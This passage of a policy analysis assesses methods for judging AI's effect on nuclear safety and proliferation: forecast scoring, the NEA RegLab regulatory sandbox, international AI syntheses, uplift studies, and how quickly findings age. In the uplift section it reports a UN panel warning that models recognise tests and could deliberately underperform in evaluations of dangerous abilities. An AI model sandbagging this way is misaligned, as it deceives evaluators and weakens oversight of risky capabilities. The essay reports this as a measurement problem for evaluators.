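A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose an expert gives a 70 per cent chance that inspectors will use AI to review video at 20 facilities by the end of 2027. She scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. After a few dozen such questions, the IAEA would have some idea whose judgement to trust. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so using forecasts in an international assessment is practical. Scoring would work badly for forecasts about secret weapons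 programmes, because decades may pass before anyone learns the outcome.

The pool of specialists is also small. Natasha Bajema, who wrote the sceptical study *Revolution or Evolution?* with Zarka, was among those who introduced and moderated sessions at the IAEA's workshop. Any agreement between the two documents may therefore partly reflect the same conversations.

### A mock application for plant monitoring

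The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) uses a more structured method, a regulatory sandbox, in its International RegLab project, which runs from March 2025 to September 2027. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a hypothetical use of a new technology before anyone has to decide on a real one. Regulators in finance, aviation and medicine used sandboxes before the nuclear industry did. In *International Regulatory Sandbox*, Sefta and Smeatham (2025) told a workshop at the US nuclear regulator that a sandbox is not a short cut through licensing and that regulators who take part are not endorsing the product.

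The use of regulatory sandboxes for nuclear AI began in Britain. According to *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency tried the approach on two applications, one concerning the structural integrity of plant and the other a robotic glove box. An international pilot in 2024 considered AI that makes maintenance decisions by itself and AI that writes safety documents.

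Participants in RegLab write down a problem or opportunity and turn it into a specific use of AI. They then draft a mock version of the case a company would have to make to its regulator on safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. They look for weak points in this case over two workshops.

About 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025 for the first full cycle. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the use case they examined, an AI system that monitors live data from many sensors for behaviour outside the plant's normal range. The owner would use it to find faults early, track changing risks, plan maintenance and, more ambitiously, justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

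An invented example shows why regulators would worry about that last use. Suppose a temperature must not exceed 350°C, and a fault can raise it by 10°C before operators notice and respond, so the owner runs the plant at no more than 340°C. If AI halves the time they take to do both, and the temperature rises steadily, the increase is only 5°C, and the owner can argue for running at 345°C. But if the plant is running at 345°C and the AI misses a fault, the operators take as long as before and the temperature reaches 355°C.

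The participants responded by insisting on several different barriers, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). A rule-based program or a physics model could check the AI's output, or the AI could provide a second opinion alongside conventional analysis. They also wanted tight limits to stop the software from working in conditions it was not trained for. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says they concluded that explainability is essential but not enough where an AI system's failure would have serious consequences. They also wanted good evidence about the data, and recommended working groups to write guidance on testing AI and managing the remaining risks.

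A general discussion would probably have missed some of the findings. For instance, the participants thought that giving a regulator access to a plant's live data would help both sides, but worried that it could make the regulator partly responsible, legally, for acting on what it saw.

RegLab can show what regulators would ask for and where there is no agreed way to provide it. The monitoring system was hypothetical, so RegLab cannot show that it works. The reported benefits include early detection of faults, but the participants had already made that one of the system's aims. Another is a larger safety margin, part of which the owner would use up by running the plant closer to its limits.

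Participants judged the exercise logical, inclusive and effective, which is encouraging, but people who have spent months on a project tend to think well of it. A better test would be whether later applicants meet fewer surprises when seeking approval. ONR plans a modest version of this test for a separate British project. The regulator will meet its partners after about a year to review progress on their plans, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). That project examined two uses of image recognition and found no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with British rules.

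ONR says that this is not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team would assess any real application. That independence is useful because one of the project's two aims was to accelerate the safe deployment of AI in nuclear installations. ONR also says it has a duty to let the companies it regulates grow, so it may still have some interest in the innovation programme's success, even though it refuses to promote nuclear power.

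None of this addresses proliferation. The RegLab mock case nominally covered safeguards, but the findings that the NEA and Nuclear News report are about operating a plant safely. A later cycle is due to cover the use of AI in preparing safety, security and safeguards cases, but it would still be about how an honest operator can satisfy a regulator. A government with a secret programme does not submit an application, so a useful sandbox on proliferation would need participants assigned to try to evade safeguards.

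### Summaries of published research

A synthesis covers far more material than a workshop. Its writers collect published studies, judge their quality and report what they support. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, had a team of more than 30 people. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, as did companies, civil society groups and senior researchers, but the writers had the final say.

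The UN's scientific panel worked much faster. Its 40 members first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from governments. They broadly agree with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point.

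This method is good at showing disagreement that a single study could not reveal. For example, the panel reports that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of about ten, and that different assumptions about the speed of adoption are an important reason.

A synthesis can also describe a measurement imprecisely. In its executive summary, the panel writes that automated chemistry laboratories have achieved more than a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery". In the body of the report, the tenfold figure is for data throughput, the amount of data a laboratory produces in a given time. More data may lead to faster discovery, but not necessarily ten times faster. Similarly, speeding up a reactor simulation does not necessarily mean finishing the reactor sooner.

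The two syntheses are also not entirely separate. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites several times. Agreement between the two syntheses is still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### The missing nuclear chapter

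The International AI Safety Report has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear risks. Its other chapters on malicious use cover criminal activity, manipulation and cyberattacks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, leaving out subjects such as copyright and environmental impacts. That scope could still include nuclear proliferation, since Allison and Herzog's argument is about what more capable models could do. A more likely reason for the omission is that there is little published evidence to summarise. Either way, the missing chapter is not a finding that the risk is small.

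Even if the next edition had such a chapter, it might miss part of the subject because the report covers general-purpose AI. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought models built for one task would help more with weapons design than generative AI would. A government could train such a model on private data without publishing anything.

The UN panel's report does not discuss nuclear technology, civil or military, partly because General Assembly resolution 79/325, which established the panel, limits its activities to "the non-military domain". The panel interprets this to exclude even chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. By the same reasoning, the panel would probably have to exclude AI assistance to a government building a nuclear bomb.

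But the resolution does not exclude everything nuclear, since power reactors and the material that inspectors check are civilian. The panel also lists malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and it could have included nuclear theft or sabotage in the same list.

The panel may return to the subject. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel can also issue shorter briefs. It has proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and governance, and possibly on space, quantum technology, law and finance. It has also offered to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could ask for a brief on AI in safeguards. The General Assembly, unlike an NPT review conference, could make that request even if one state objected.

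Neither the IAEA nor the UN panel has yet assessed the proliferation risk. The IAEA has the inspectors and the data, but in its 2025 summary it acknowledged the risk without estimating it. The UN panel is independent and has a wide membership, but lacks a clear mandate to assess this risk.

### Measuring uplift

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people with a task. Researchers divide participants into two groups at random. One group may use AI as well as ordinary tools such as a web search, and the other may use only the ordinary tools. Experts then mark the results without knowing which group produced them:

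uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has better engineers. The control group provides a baseline, which most claims about AI and nuclear technology lack.

The number of participants matters a great deal. Suppose that 10 per cent of people succeed without AI and 20 per cent with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false result, each group needs about:

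n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 people

With 20 people in each group, the researchers would have only about one chance in seven of detecting that AI had doubled the success rate. A small study that finds no uplift is therefore not very reassuring.

In a study of nuclear work, the participants should not be members of the public but competent engineers who lack some specialised knowledge, since they are the people of most concern. It would be hard to recruit 400 of them for a task lasting several weeks. The task would also have to be short, whereas a weapons programme takes years and depends on how well thousands of people work together.

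The law is a bigger obstacle. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Officials have long held that this includes information private citizens work out for themselves. A participant who did well might produce a secret document that an ordinary researcher could not lawfully mark or publish. In a country without nuclear weapons, a realistic exercise could also look like a breach of the NPT.

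A government weapons laboratory can overcome some of these limits, as the NNSA did when it tested Anthropic's models, but a secret result is of little use to a diplomat or inspector who is not allowed to see it.

Researchers outside government could use a harmless substitute task, such as asking engineers to find out why a pump in a chemical plant keeps failing. They could publish everything, and would learn something about how AI helps with practical engineering. They would still have to judge how far the results apply to a secret enrichment plant.

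The resulting claims can be very cautious. In biology, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is a reason for precaution, but it is much weaker than a finding that the models did help.

Other problems affect tests in any field. Web searches now often return answers written by AI, so a careless study may compare two AI tools and find little difference. AI models have also become better at recognising tests. The United Nations panel warns that a model could deliberately perform worse in an assessment of dangerous abilities, which would make the measured uplift too low. An accurate figure also requires a version of the model without its safeguards, which usually only the developer can provide.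 According to the panel, even government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share.

### How quickly an assessment ages

STR-406 describes AI as a technology that "does not reason but generates patterns from data". This claim can easily be tested against later results. At the time of the workshop, in January 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, was 19 per cent. The UN panel gives the best score in 2026 as 88 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, the best models' score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. Several AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

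The panel agrees that models memorise answers to public tests, but memory alone cannot explain the Olympiad medals, because the Olympiad sets new problems every year. If reasoning means working through several steps to solve an unfamiliar problem, the sentence in STR-406 is wrong about the models of 2026.

The 2025 wording is more accurate as a description of how the models learn. The panel still describes language models as systems that learn to predict the next piece of text, but it also writes in the same report that AI has moved from pattern recognition towards "active reasoning", so its members evidently consider the two compatible. An IAEA manager who relied on the 2025 wording might never try a model on a job that needs several steps of inference, such as finding a contradiction between a state's declaration, its imports and its published research.

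The UN panel's later findings are consistent with other parts of the workshop summary. The workshop participants expected AI to move gradually from a tool towards an autonomous agent, and the panel describes that shift as under way. The participants also warned about plausible but false answers, and the panel still finds that models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text.

A rough calculation shows how much can change between a workshop and its use. The panel cites research in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the trend continued:

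growth = 2^(months passed / months to double)

About 22 months passed between the January 2025 workshop and early December 2026, so the tasks would have become between 9 and 45 times longer. Even in the six months between RegLab's meeting in Toronto and Nuclear News' account of its findings, they would have become about two or three times longer. These figures are for software, and nobody has shown that AI's help with nuclear engineering grows at the same rate.

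RegLab's findings should nevertheless hold for longer than the sentence about reasoning, because they depend less on what AI can do. A plant will still need a second barrier if its monitoring software is excellent but sometimes fails. Bajema and Zarka's point that a weapons programme needs material and large plants should also last. Their finding that generative AI was only a modest aid to design is much more likely to become outdated, because it rests on what experts thought of the models available in about 2025.

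### Five criteria for every method

Readers can judge each of these assessments by asking what the assessors compared AI with, whether they measured an outcome, whether they gave a probability, whether they had a stake in the answer, and when they will reassess.

| Method | Stated baseline | Measured outcome | Probability | Independence | Date of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA technical meeting, 2021 | None for the meeting as a whole | Only in studies that participants cited | None | Host promotes nuclear technology and AI | None stated |
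| IAEA foresight workshop, 2025 | None | None | None | Outside experts, but the host edited the summary and uses AI itself | None stated |
| RegLab, first cycle | Existing regulatory expectations | None, because the system was hypothetical | None | Regulators and industry worked together | New topics until 2027, but no stated date for revising this one |
| International AI Safety Report | Depends on the study cited | Other people's results | Forecasts of AI progress | Writers controlled the content | Editions in 2025 and 2026, with two updates between them |
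| UN scientific panel | Depends on the study cited | Other people's results | Other people's economic forecasts | Members serve in a personal capacity | Yearly; first full report due in 2027 |
| Uplift study | Same task without AI | Yes | A margin of error for the test task only | Usually depends on a developer or a government laboratory | Needed for each important new model |

The uplift study does best on measurement, but secrecy and dependence on developers weaken it. The UN panel does well on independence and revision but has not addressed the nuclear question. Meeting one criterion does not make up for failing another. Allison and Herzog's formal model, for instance, calculates exact probabilities from inputs that nobody has measured.

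The criteria also matter more for some purposes than for others. An engineer looking for ways to use AI in a fusion laboratory doesn't need a probability, so the 2021 roadmap is useful to her. A government deciding whether to pay for twice as many inspections needs a baseline and an estimate of the risk, so the phrase "may be used in nuclear material production" is of almost no use to it.

The following invented statement meets all five criteria. In March 2027, engineers with AI took an average of six hours to find a fault in a civilian chemical plant, while engineers with only a web search took nine. A group with no stake in nuclear power or AI then estimated a 15 per cent chance that AI would save the builders of a new enrichment plant more than a year, and promised to repeat the trial in September. The estimate would still be a judgement, because finding a fault in a chemical plant is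 different from building an enrichment plant, but readers would know what it was based on and when to stop relying on it.
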